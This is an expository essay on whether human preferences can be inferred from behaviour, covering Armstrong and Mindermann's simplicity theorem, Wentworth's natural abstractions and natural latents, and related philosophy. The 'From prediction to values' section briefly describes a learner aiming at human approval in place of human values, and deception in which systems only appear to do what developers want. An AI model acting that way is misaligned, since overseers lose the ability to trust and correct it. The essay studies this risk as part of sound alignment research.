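# Natural abstractions as an answer to the unidentifiability of human preferences

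## Why simplicity does not separate preferences from irrationality

The unidentifiability of human preferences is a problem in inferring what people want from what they do. People's actions depend on both what they want and the mistakes they make in pursuing it, but an observer sees only the actions. Someone who smokes may want to smoke, or may want to stop and keep failing. Even a record of what the smoker would do in every possible situation fits both explanations, along with many stranger ones.

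The problem matters in practice because researchers want machines to learn goals from people. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. A machine could then pursue those goals itself, perhaps more competently than the person it watched. Most methods assume that people choose optimally, or optimally with some random noise, although psychologists have documented systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a machine can learn if nobody tells it in advance how people err. They proved that some absurd explanations of human behaviour are close to the simplest ones available, and argued that the sensible explanation is not. One possible reply draws on the alignment researcher John Wentworth's view that many different learners arrive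 at the same "natural" concepts. According to this reply, an explanation's simplicity changes when a learner measures it in those concepts. Whether the reply works depends on exactly what the theorem establishes.

### Policies, planners and rewards

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a person moves through a set of states and picks one of finitely many actions in each state. A policy specifies what the person would do in every state, including states that never come up. A reward function, R, represents the person's preferences by giving each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner, p, maps each reward function to a policy and represents all of the person's rationality and irrationality. A planner and a reward function form a decomposition of the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

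The observer in this model knows the person's policy and the environment perfectly. It can already predict everything the person does, so it would learn nothing from watching more.

For example, a woman may have two choices a day. In the morning she can run or rest, and in the evening she can smoke or abstain. She runs and she smokes. Most people would say that she wants to be healthy but gives in to smoking in the evening. This is the intended decomposition, the one people would accept as a fair account of her preferences and biases. Its reward function gives 1 for running, 1 for abstaining and 0 for anything else. Its planner picks the action with the highest reward in the morning and the one with the lowest reward in the evening. This is a crude model of addiction, but it reproduces her behavior.

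So do at least four others.

| Decomposition | Reward: run / rest | Reward: smoke / abstain | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | highest reward in the morning, lowest in the evening |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | run and smoke, whatever the rewards are |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | always the highest reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | always the lowest reward |
| Sign-flipped | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | lowest reward in the morning, highest in the evening |

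The indifferent planner has her habits built into it and ignores the reward function, which is zero everywhere. The greedy decomposition puts the habits into the reward function: she gets 1 for following her policy, and she always picks the option with the highest reward. The anti-greedy decomposition negates both parts of the greedy one, so she gets −1 for following her policy and always picks the option with the lowest reward. These three decompositions are degenerate because they fit the policy by making either the planner or the reward function trivial. The sign-flipped decomposition negates both the planner and the reward function of the intended one, and neither is trivial. In the morning she picks the lowest reward, which is the −1 for running, and in the evening she picks the highest, which is the 0 for smoking.

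A machine that maximised these reward functions for her would push her towards very different lives. Her best day is running and abstaining under the intended function, running and smoking under the greedy one, resting and abstaining under the anti-greedy one, and resting and smoking under the sign-flipped one. These are the only four kinds of day open to her, and all four are equally good under the indifferent decomposition.

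The person's behaviour excludes no reward function, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and returns her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann add a lower bound on regret, taken from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. The regret of a policy is the reward it gives up compared with the best possible policy. Whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

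Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and an observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. More environments don't help to separate preferences from irrationality, because the policy already covers every situation.

### The proof

When too many theories fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Kolmogorov complexity makes the rule exact by defining an object's complexity as the length of the shortest program, in a given programming language, that outputs the object.

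The choice of language matters. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one to the other, but that constant can be as large as one likes. Somebody could rig a language so that the single symbol "0" outputs the intended decomposition and every other decomposition takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require that the language be reasonable, in the sense that a few basic operations are short in it:

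- apply a planner to a reward function, which gives a policy;
- turn a policy into the planner that always returns it, or into the reward function that gives 1 for following it;
- attach the zero reward function to a planner, or the greedy planner to a reward function;
- negate both halves of a decomposition, where the negative of a planner responds to each reward function as the original would respond to its opposite: −p(R) = p(−R).

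Each of these seems to need little code. The greedy planner, for instance, needs a loop over the actions, a comparison and a place to store the best action so far. A language is c-reasonable if it takes at most c extra bits to get from any decomposition to its sign-flipped version, or to any of the three degenerate decompositions of the same policy.

Their Proposition 7 places the degenerate decompositions within c bits of the minimum. The proof is short.

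1. Among all decompositions of the policy π, take the one with the shortest program. Call it (p, R) and call the length of its program m.
2. Apply p to R. The result is π.
3. From π, build the indifferent planner and attach the zero reward function. Or build the reward function for following π and attach the greedy planner. Or do the latter and negate both halves.
4. In a c-reasonable language each of these constructions adds at most c bits, so each degenerate decomposition has a complexity of at most m + c. Each one also yields π, so none can have a complexity below m.

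In Proposition 8, the sign flip negates both halves of (p, R) to give (−p, −R), which also fits the policy because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Negation adds at most c bits to the description. Since negating again restores the original, the two descriptions differ in length by at most c bits.

The proof in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) gives no value for c. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, complained that the constant could be large and that the submitted draft gave no upper bound on it. With a large constant, "among the simplest" covers an enormous set of candidates. The final version addresses this by defining a reasonable language as one whose c seems intuitively low enough. A low c is a fair assumption for ordinary programming languages, but the proof doesn't establish it.

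Occam's razor still does not separate preferences from irrationality when simplicity includes running time as well as program length. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that the indifferent decomposition runs about as fast as the policy, and that the greedy and anti-greedy decompositions do too if the planner has access to the reward function's source code.

### Where the intended decomposition lies

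Both propositions hold for any policy, human or not, and neither determines how complex the intended decomposition is. If the intended decomposition were the simplest one, a learner that strictly followed Occam's razor would find it. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is much more complex than the simplest one, but they state this as Conjecture 9 and call their case for it mostly qualitative.

One argument is that human irrationality is complex. In anchoring experiments, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security number offered more or less for goods depending on those digits. A decomposition has to specify how strong this bias is for a given person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements about what counts as rational also vary, so picking one decomposition means making choices that the policy does not settle.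 Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple route from behaviour to preferences without finding one.

Armstrong later condensed this argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* (2021), where he claimed that human preferences and biases together contain more information than the full human policy does. Extracting them therefore requires information from outside. He and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, which are assumptions about preferences or rationality that observation alone cannot supply.

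In the runner's case, the extra information would be a record of which choices are mistakes. The greedy decomposition treats none of her choices as mistakes and the anti-greedy one treats them all as mistakes, but the intended decomposition has to specify which ones are. Over a life with n two-way choices, there are 2^n ways to mark the choices as sincere or mistaken, and each fits the policy with a suitable reward function. Singling out one takes about n bits, unless the marks follow some short rule.

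One reader doubted the information argument because behaviour is full of detail that a description in terms of wants and errors leaves out. Everyday descriptions do leave detail out, but a decomposition in the theorem's sense must reproduce the policy exactly, so it cannot omit any. A reply in the same discussion argued that "people are always fully rational and do what they want" already explains all of human behaviour, more simply than any account that includes biases.

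### Kokotajlo's objection

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that none of this shows that the intended decomposition is more complex than the minimum. If the shortest way to generate a human policy is to write down the person's actual planner and reward function and run the planner on the reward function, Proposition 7 would still hold. But each degenerate decomposition must contain a copy of the policy, and the shortest way to write that copy would be the intended decomposition. The degenerate ones would therefore be slightly longer, and simplicity would pick the right answer.

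The arguments for Conjecture 9 do little to rule out this possibility. A messy brain in a varied world will have a complex policy however one writes it down, so the intricacy of human bias is not evidence that the intended decomposition is longer than the shortest program for the policy. Containing more information than the policy also doesn't make the decomposition more complex. Many different mechanisms can produce the same policy, so any particular mechanism contains more information than the policy does, even the shortest one, whose length is by definition the complexity of the policy. The long and fruitless search is weak evidence of complexity too, since physicists have not finished searching for the laws of nature either.

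Kokotajlo thought the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning applies to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions. One can always construct degenerate rivals, such as an empty void plus the law "and then this exact history happens", or the whole history as the initial condition plus laws that do nothing. Like the degenerate decompositions, these are at most slightly longer than the best theory, because they can use the best theory to specify the history. Few philosophers of science would conclude that Occam's razor is useless for finding the laws of nature.

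A hypothesis within c bits of the minimum can still be much less probable than the simplest one. The standard way to turn complexity into probability gives each hypothesis a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a hypothesis only 5 bits longer than the simplest starts out 32 times less probable.

Those odds help only if the intended decomposition is the shorter one, and there is little reason to expect that for the sign flip. In ordinary words, the flipped decomposition of the runner is that she wants to rest and to smoke, and gets her mornings wrong. This is as short as saying that she wants to run and abstain, and gets her evenings wrong. Kokotajlo likened the flip to a physical theory with two cancelling inversions added, which is plainly longer than the original theory, but the flipped description of the runner contains no double negative. The number of rivals also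 matters, because thirty-two of them, each 5 bits longer than the favourite, together have as much weight as the favourite.

Armstrong was not much worried about the three degenerate decompositions, since two bits of information are enough to exclude them, but he pointed out that others nearly as bad would remain. For example, one could treat the runner as indifferent in the morning and greedy in the evening, which spreads the complexity over both the planner and the reward function and so escapes any rule against trivial versions of either. Excluding these decompositions takes more information, and anyone who supplies enough of it has specified the intended decomposition by hand.

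He also repaired the information argument. From the intended decomposition, one can compute how far each of the person's choices falls short of the best one. A program for the intended decomposition must therefore be at least about as long as the shortest program that outputs both the policy and this map of errors. For the degenerate decompositions, the map is trivial because it has the same value everywhere. So the intended decomposition is more complex than the policy unless there is a simple way to derive the map of errors from the policy, and nobody has found one.

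Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what is in dispute, and he was right about the logic. If human policies come from something like the intended planner and reward function, the shortest program already contains the map. Armstrong's evidence is the failed search, which gives Conjecture 9 some support but does not prove it.

### Physics and preferences

The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagined a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. The two theories make identical predictions, so no observation will ever favour one over the other, and it makes no practical difference which one a physicist uses. With preferences, choosing between equally predictive accounts is the problem, because a machine will go on to maximise one of them. A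 commenter gave two examples. A machine might conclude that someone who drinks coffee every day would really prefer not to and is stuck in a habit. With a different model of human error, it might conclude that people really want heroin and that their failure to try it is the mistake.

Kokotajlo answered this too, arguing that physicists want more than predictions. They also ask what would have happened if somebody had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. To answer that, they need to change the conditions while holding the laws fixed. Under the degenerate law "this exact history happens", posting the codes would have changed nothing.

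The parallel is real, but the evidence differs in the two cases. A physical law maps the state of the world at one moment to its state at the next, so the history of the universe contains a huge number of examples of the same law applied to different inputs. A planner maps a whole reward function to a whole policy, so for any one person an observer sees only one output of the planner and none of its inputs. Physicists also have some reason to think that the world runs on a short law that stays the same whatever the starting point, but hardly anyone thinks that a human brain stores one reward function and maximises it.

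Other kinds of evidence have the same problem. Someone who says "if I were more rational I would be out running" seems to be telling the observer how to decompose her policy. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considered a machine that has psychology papers, Wikipedia, human fiction and the policies of every living person. One of the simplest explanations of all this is still that everyone is always rational and that people write these texts to serve their own ends, as a dishonest politician gives a speech. Armstrong did not regard this as radical scepticism. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, which in his view means that they share normative assumptions.

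### Whether there is a fact to find

The dispute about program lengths reflects a disagreement about what preferences are. The commenter Veedrac, whom Armstrong answered in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, accepted the result about abstract planners and reward functions but doubted that it applies to people. In Veedrac's view, it might still be simpler to describe a physical person as pursuing something good with ordinary competence than as pursuing something bad with perfectly inverted competence.

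Armstrong replied that a person's preferences are an interpretation that an observer adopts for some purpose, not a fact about the person. People find it easy to see others as flawed pursuers of good things because evolution gave them machinery for empathy. He compared this to explaining thunder by saying "Thor is angry", which comes easily to a human mind but is a far more complex hypothesis than electromagnetism for a mind without that machinery.

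Veedrac disagreed, offering temperature as a counterexample. A temperature scale can give hotter things either larger or smaller numbers, and simplicity hardly favours either choice, yet some things are still hotter than others. Similarly, a reward function might be arbitrary only in its notation, and not in the preference it represents. Armstrong still held that a generic outside observer would not ascribe any specific set of preferences to humans, and that a machine would need something like human empathy to separate people's preferences from their irrationality the way people do.

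The temperature example shows that an ambiguous number can stand for an unambiguous quantity, but it doesn't give a machine a way to identify which features of a person correspond to temperature. If such features exist, they would have to be found in the person's internal workings, and the theorem is only about behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of a poker player to acknowledge that an agent's algorithm may reveal information that can't be inferred from its behaviour.

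Kokotajlo suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient after all, though for a different reason. Better theories of the brain will probably introduce new concepts, and the shortest account of how a person produces behaviour may then have many parts, none of them labelled "planner" or "reward". People would still have to argue about which parts a machine should serve and which it should correct.

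## Measuring simplicity in the concepts of a learned world model

Armstrong and Mindermann measured how simple an explanation is when written in an ordinary programming language, in which nobody has yet defined what it means to want something or make a mistake. People who explain the runner's behaviour start with thousands of concepts that such a language lacks. Wentworth's work suggests that a machine that predicts the world well would acquire many of the same concepts, and that human values might have a short description in terms of them. A system's world model is the internal model it uses to predict what it observes, and its ontology is the set of concepts in which that model represents the world.

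### What survives at a distance

Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) claims that, for most systems, a few numbers can hold all the information that matters far away from the system, even though the system itself is vastly more detailed. It also claims that many different kinds of learners will come to use approximately these summaries as their concepts, and that humans already do.

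Someone looking at a tree from across a field, for example, learns almost nothing about the exact positions of its molecules. Those positions have some effect on the air in between, but nobody could recover them without knowing how each air molecule was moving. Only a small summary of the tree gets through this noise. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it captures everything about a thing that is relevant far away, without depending much on what exactly "far away" means. The distance need not be physical, since the concept "tree" also summarises what one tree reveals about other trees.

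In his view, learners converge on such concepts because their capacity is limited. A system that could track every molecule would not need summaries. Real systems cannot handle that much information, so those that predict well must keep only what is relevant elsewhere in the world.

The two claims need separate support. In slides titled *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that small summaries must exist fairly often, or science would not work the way it does. This is a good argument about the world, but it doesn't show what a given machine will learn. He made the same distinction in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, where he described abstraction as mostly a matter of how the world is structured. It is a further, nontrivial claim that evolution or training produces systems whose internals reflect this structure.

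One reviewer of Wentworth's work thought that which concepts are natural depends on the learner's tendencies as well as on the world. Human brains and image-recognition networks both look for patterns that recur and that occupy one region of space and time. Neither seems to have the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part". People can form that concept when asked, but it would hardly ever occur to them, so the reviewer took naturalness to be a matter of degree. The reviewer also expected future learners to share these tendencies, so this point refines Wentworth's view without undermining it.

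### Containing a concept and pointing to it

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) uses trees to illustrate why good prediction is not enough. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees. But to use the simulation to count the trees, or to grow more of them, one would first have to specify which arrangements of molecules are trees, and that specification is long. Wentworth calls this specification the embedding of the concept in the model.

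Trained neural networks have much shorter embeddings. In many of them, the activity of one neuron, or of a particular combination of a few, tracks whether there is a tree in the picture. This happens across a range of designs and training data, so it can't depend on a rare feature of one network. Wentworth argues that it happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction and these networks have too little capacity to do without it.

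Human values raise the same difficulty. A molecular simulation of the runner would predict everything she does, so it would contain her values in whatever sense her body does, but it wouldn't give a machine a way to use them as a goal. The researcher Steven Byrnes similarly asked, in the discussion of Armstrong's post on learning human preferences, whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a function that took a snapshot of the model and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. That function would serve the same purpose as Wentworth's embedding.

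### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) formalizes part of this idea. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. They make identical predictions about two observable parts of it, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those predictions with different latents (variables that nobody observes directly). Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

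The guarantee depends on two conditions that a latent Λ may satisfy:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Anyone who knows Λ gains nothing further about one part by looking at the other.
- Redundancy: each part is enough on its own to determine Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent satisfies both. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in any sizeable region. Someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in a distant one.

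The main theorem is that if one latent mediates between the parts, and another is redundant across them, then the mediating latent determines the redundant one. In the exact case with two parts, X₁ and X₂, the redundant latent can be computed from either part alone, as f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂), so these two quantities are always equal. Given the value of the mediating latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two quantities that are both independent and always equal must be constant, so the redundant latent has a single value for each value of the mediating one.

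Alice gets her guarantee if her latent is natural, because it is then redundant and any mediating latent Bob uses determines it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob is free to use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, because either one trivially mediates between the two. For Alice's latent to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must therefore be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition. It also follows that two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, though they may differ in notation, as temperature scales do.

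The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observables and on how to divide the observables into parts, and that Bob's latent accounts for all of the dependence between those parts. It also assumes that a natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if some quantity has the same value whichever part one computes it from, and the parts are independent given that value. Few real systems meet these two conditions exactly, but the theorem allows for small errors, measured in bits.

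Wentworth and Lorell calculate the size of the error for a coin. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether most flips were heads or tails. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly, because the two batches are independent given the bias. The median is approximately redundant, because both batches almost always have the same one, except when the coin is nearly fair. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is substantially uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That range covers about 6% of the possibilities, and within it the uncertainty is about one bit. The exact calculation gives an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first median for someone who sees only the second batch. By the theorem,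 the bias then determines the median to within twice that, or about 0.12 bits.

Neither the bias nor the median is an exact natural latent. The bias mediates between the two batches, but it can't be determined exactly from any finite batch. The median is easy to recover from either batch, but it doesn't mediate. Coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time both have a median of heads, so someone who knew only the median could still learn a lot about the second batch from the first. The bias is close to being a natural latent, and it gets closer with larger batches.

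The theorem's main limitation for the argument about human values is that it does not bound the length of the translation. If Bob's latent is the position and speed of every molecule in half of the gas, temperature is a function of it, but Bob may need a long program to compute that function. The forest simulation has the same problem. Showing that a short translation exists requires the argument from limited capacity. The theorem supports that argument because it makes a natural latent the smallest of all the mediating ones, and limited capacity favors using the smallest. Wentworth and Lorell say one should intuitively expect this, but they don't prove it.

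### From prediction to values

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argues that human values may be a natural abstraction even though they are an untidy collection of heuristics that happened to help people's ancestors reproduce. Trees are just as untidy on the inside, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He thinks "human" is one too, because it summarises what one person reveals about people elsewhere. Values are a property of humans rather than a separate object, so he compares them to a tree's branching pattern. The information in the concept "tree" divides roughly into components, including branching, and he expected values to be a similar component of "human". This step rests on an analogy, and he did not claim to be very sure of it. In 2020 he estimated a roughly 70% chance that a broad range of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

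A machine that has such an embedding of human values will not necessarily act on it. Developers might train it further on data about what people want, but such data are always a proxy, since they record what people approved of or asked for. A learner with enough clean data could model the recording process itself and aim at approval. Wentworth considered what would happen if the data were too noisy for that but still consistent with what people value. A learner that starts from the trained predictive model can then score well by using its existing embedding of human values as a proxy for the data.

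For this to work, the data must be good enough to indicate human values but too poor to reveal how people collected it. Wentworth warned that there might be no such data. Assuming that the simple embedding exists, he gave this path a 10–20% chance. He thought the most likely failure was deception in a broad sense, where developers keep whichever systems appear to do what they want. Multiplying the 10–20% by his probability that the embedding exists gives 7–14%, which fits his overall short-term figure of about 10%. He halved that figure for the long term, when AI systems would be designing their successors.

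These figures describe what would happen if nobody made a special effort. Researchers could also search a network for the embedding directly, but Wentworth doubted that they would recognise it, because nobody knows what kind of mathematical object human values are. He considered it an advantage that his approach does not require knowing this in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people have a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. His argument requires only that human values, whatever form they take, have "low marginal complexity in a system which has learned lots of natural abstractions".

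Let W be the world model and x the thing to describe. We can read the marginal complexity of x given W as the length of the extra program needed to describe x when W is already available. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is at most the complexity of W plus this marginal complexity, apart from a small constant. So x can require a very long description from scratch but only a short one given W, which the learner must encode anyway to predict the world.

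### The reply to Armstrong and Mindermann

Wentworth compares his approach with inverse reinforcement learning, but he doesn't discuss the proof that simplicity fails to separate preferences from irrationality. A reply to that proof, reconstructed from his argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Learners that predict the world well with limited capacity arrive at roughly the same ontology, and it is close to the human one.
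2. Human values have a short description in that ontology.
3. A few labels are enough to pick out this description from the other short ones. A label is an example that a person has marked as showing a preference, a bias, or a good or bad outcome.
4. Therefore a learner that measures simplicity relative to that ontology can recover human values from a few labels.

This ontology is useful for predicting everything else, unlike the rigged language that Armstrong and Mindermann ruled out, and human values would have a short description in it without anyone arranging that. Wentworth's reply also changes what the learner searches for. It has to find one concept in a model that already makes the predictions, rather than fully decompose a policy, and it may never specify a planner.

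Armstrong came close to discussing this reply in August 2020. With help from Rebecca Gorman, he restated the theorem in terms of latent variables, by which he meant anything one can deduce from a policy in a simple or natural way. He expected every such variable to mix preferences, beliefs and biases, because otherwise simple variables would be enough to separate them. If he is right, values have no short description in terms of a person's policy. This weakens the reply but doesn't refute it, because Wentworth's learner models much more of the world than one person's policy. But Armstrong's optimistic scenario resembles the premise about labels. In it, a person labels a few examples, such as a case of anchoring as a bias, and the machine then understands the word "preference" well enough to learn the rest from psychology papers and novels.

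A comment under Armstrong's article linked to *Alignment By Default* on the day the article appeared. One of Wentworth's readers in turn cited Armstrong and described a person who believes in eating less but longs to overeat, and so alternates between binges and fasts. A machine that predicts this pattern well might conclude that the person wants the binges too. Ruling that out would require an assumption about which part of the person counts.

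### How many labels

The mathematician and alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy restated Wentworth's argument in terms of learning theory when she reviewed *Alignment By Default*. In her version, a machine has a long stream of observations to predict and only occasionally receives a label. If the rule behind the labels is complex, learning it from labels alone takes many labels. But if the rule is simple relative to the process that generates the observations, the machine can learn that process from the unlabelled observations and then needs far fewer labels to learn the rule. Kosoy was confident that someone could make this rigorous, and Wentworth agreed with the restatement.

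A standard result in learning theory shows how large the saving could be. Suppose there are N candidate concepts, one of them correct, and that each label records whether a randomly chosen case falls under the correct one. Call a candidate bad if it misclassifies more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad candidate agrees with one random label with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent labels with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than N bad candidates, so the chance that any of them fits all m labels is below N · e^(−εm). To keep this chance at or below δ, it is enough to have

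m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

labels. If it takes b bits to name a concept, there are N = 2^b candidates. With δ = 0.01, which means 99% confidence, the numbers come out as follows.

| Bits needed to name the concept | Labels for at most 10% error | Labels for at most 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 185 | about 18,500 |
| 1,000 | about 7,000 | about 698,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 6.9 million | about 693 million |

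Twenty bits are enough to name one neuron in a network of a million. If 20 bits were also enough to specify human values, one person could supply the required 185 labels in an afternoon. At 10% error, each additional bit requires about seven more labels, so the case for "a few labels" depends almost entirely on how short the description is. An error rate of 10% is also high for a machine that acts on someone's behalf, and halving the permitted error doubles the number of labels required. The formula gives a number of labels that is always sufficient, but a lucky choice of examples could need fewer.

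People seem to learn concepts from very few examples. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies pick up new words from a handful of uses, so they must have done nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. In another example from the reviewer who proposed "head or thumb", a stranger who shares no language with you points to two power outlets. You would assume the stranger means power outlets, not "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver", although both fit.

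Kosoy still found Wentworth too optimistic. Natural abstractions can reduce the number of labels a machine needs, but not to zero. The machine also needs some model of how the labels relate to what people value, and that model can be wrong.

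## Whether a better ontology removes the wrong decompositions

Suppose Wentworth is right about convergence, and a machine has learned a world model O whose concepts are close to human ones. The machine needs O for prediction anyway, so O adds no extra complexity. The question is whether simplicity, measured relative to O, now favours the intended decomposition.

### The theorem with a world model given

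Let K(x | O) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can consult O. Both of Armstrong and Mindermann's propositions also hold for this measure.

1. Their case for a small c rests on a few basic operations being short programs. A program can ignore O, so these operations are no longer with O than without it.
2. Negating both halves of (p, R) therefore still adds at most c bits, so K(−p, −R | O) ≤ K(p, R | O) + c, and the same bound holds in the other direction.
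3. Turning the policy's simplest decomposition relative to O into a degenerate one also adds at most c bits.

If O shortens the intended decomposition from a million bits to 1,000, the sign-flipped one and the three degenerate ones each take at most 1,000 + c bits.

O could still make Conjecture 9 false, since the intended decomposition might be among the simplest relative to O. That would be a gain, but its rivals would also be among the simplest. Under the usual weighting, a prior can favour the intended decomposition over any one of these rivals by at most 2^c to 1. If O already contains a concept of wanting, the flipped version may need a few extra bits for the negations, which is a small margin when there are many rivals.

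A better ontology therefore can't solve the problem if all it provides is a new prior over decompositions. The learner also has to exclude some decompositions from consideration, examine the person's internal workings, or use labels.

### What justifies the choice of language

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their theorem is false in rigged languages, and they say that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. A defender of the reply could choose a language that has no short way to express the wrong decompositions, but would have to justify that choice without knowing which ones are wrong.

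Philosophers have had a similar argument about what words refer to. Hilary Putnam argued that nothing ties words to particular things except our intention that our theories come out true. David Lewis (1984) concluded in *Putnam's Paradox* that, on this view, almost any world can make almost any theory true under some assignment of things to words. Sider (2022) gives an example in *Dasgupta's Detonation*: "All cows are mammals" stays true if "cow" refers to jelly beans, provided that "mammal" refers to a set that includes all the jelly beans. The change to "mammal" makes up for the change to "cow", just as a flipped planner makes up for a flipped reward function.

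Lewis had found the same problem in beliefs and desires a year earlier, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. His interpretation of a person consists of two functions. C gives the probability of each way the world might be, and V gives how desirable it would be. An interpretation fits if the person always does what C and V rank highest, given the evidence so far. If two possible worlds are identical in everything the person will ever observe or do, we can swap their values of C and V and the interpretation will still fit.

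For example, a woman may give to a famine charity that either feeds people or secretly poisons them, and she will never learn which. On the sensible interpretation, she is 99% sure that it feeds them and values that at 10, while she values the poisoning at −100. The expected value of giving is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. After the swap, she is 99% sure that it poisons them and values that at 10, while she values feeding them at −100. The expected value is still 8.9, so she still gives. She is rational on both interpretations, so this ambiguity can arise without biases.

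Lewis answered Putnam that some things are better suited to being referred to than others. Natural properties follow real divisions in the world, and other things being equal, the right interpretation assigns the most natural referents. Naturalness comes in degrees. The class of silver things is more natural than the class of metal things, which is more natural than the class of green things. Lewis thought that interpreting beliefs and desires also requires natural properties. The reply to Armstrong and Mindermann has the same structure, with Wentworth's natural abstractions in place of Lewis's natural properties.

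Putnam objected that any such constraint is "just more theory", because stating it adds sentences to the theory that need interpreting like all the others. Lewis replied that an interpretation must conform to the constraint itself, not just make a description of it true. A developer can impose the constraint by building a learner that can search only over natural concepts. Adding "human preferences are natural concepts" to a machine's training text only gives it one more sentence to explain, possibly in a degenerate way. Wentworth relies on limited capacity, which constrains a learner whether or not it has a theory about that limit.

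Lewis could also argue that words clearly refer, so some constraint must exist even if nobody knows what it is. This doesn't help a developer, who needs to know which constraint to build in. Naturalness also does little to rule out the sign flip. Running and resting are equally natural, so favouring natural concepts gives no reason to prefer "she wants to run" to "she wants to rest".

Sider holds that a rival meaning for a word makes a claim less objective only if it is as natural as the actual meaning and can do the same job in the language. Calling an apple-liqueur drink a "martini" stretches the word, but calling a cow a "martini" would use the word for a different purpose. Flipped preferences are natural enough, so one would have to object that they don't do the job of preferences, perhaps because they have the wrong connections to pleasure, effort and regret. That may well be right,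 but it is an assumption about what preferences are, and so a normative assumption.

### Looking inside the agent

If preferences have a distinctive function, it may show in how a person works internally. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want Bob, expect to lose, and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and either of two algorithms produces the call.

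| Motive | How Alice estimates her chance of winning | When she calls |
|---|---|---|
| Money | from the cards | if the chance is above one half |
| Love | from Bob's behaviour | if the chance is below one half |

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading Alice's algorithm reveals her motive only if the names in it mean what they appear to mean. If we rename the estimate in the love algorithm "chance of losing" and change nothing else, the algorithm describes someone who wants money, thinks that confident players are bluffing, and calls when she is unlikely to lose.

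Armstrong later distinguished three levels of access to an agent. Black-box access reveals its policy. White-box access also reveals its algorithm, including how the modules connect, but without meaningful names. Structured white-box access adds tags such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". He thinks simplicity works very well for inferring an algorithm from a policy, even though several algorithms always fit, but fails for inferring the tags from an algorithm.

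Suppose that two modules take in observations and pass their results to a third, which chooses the action. We can label either of the first two as beliefs and the other as preferences without changing the diagram. We can also put both labels on short pieces of wiring and call everything else the action selector. This last labeling is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't have to specify where the modules begin and end.

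One commenter objected that boundaries between modules add little to a program's length, and that modules make programs shorter overall. In hockey, the teams switch ends at the start of the second period. A description that separates what each team wants from how it plays only has to change which net each team is attacking. The commenter argued that preferences should be useful to a machine for the same reason, because they help predict how people will change their plans when they learn something new. Armstrong replied that the division that best shortens an algorithm is probably not the one that best separates preferences from everything else. He said people find it easy to separate out preferences because they have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. He granted that a machine might find it easy too, and said this was worth investigating empirically.

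The hockey example is favourable because the observer sees the same skills serve two different goals, whereas the runner's policy shows her planner applied to only one reward function.

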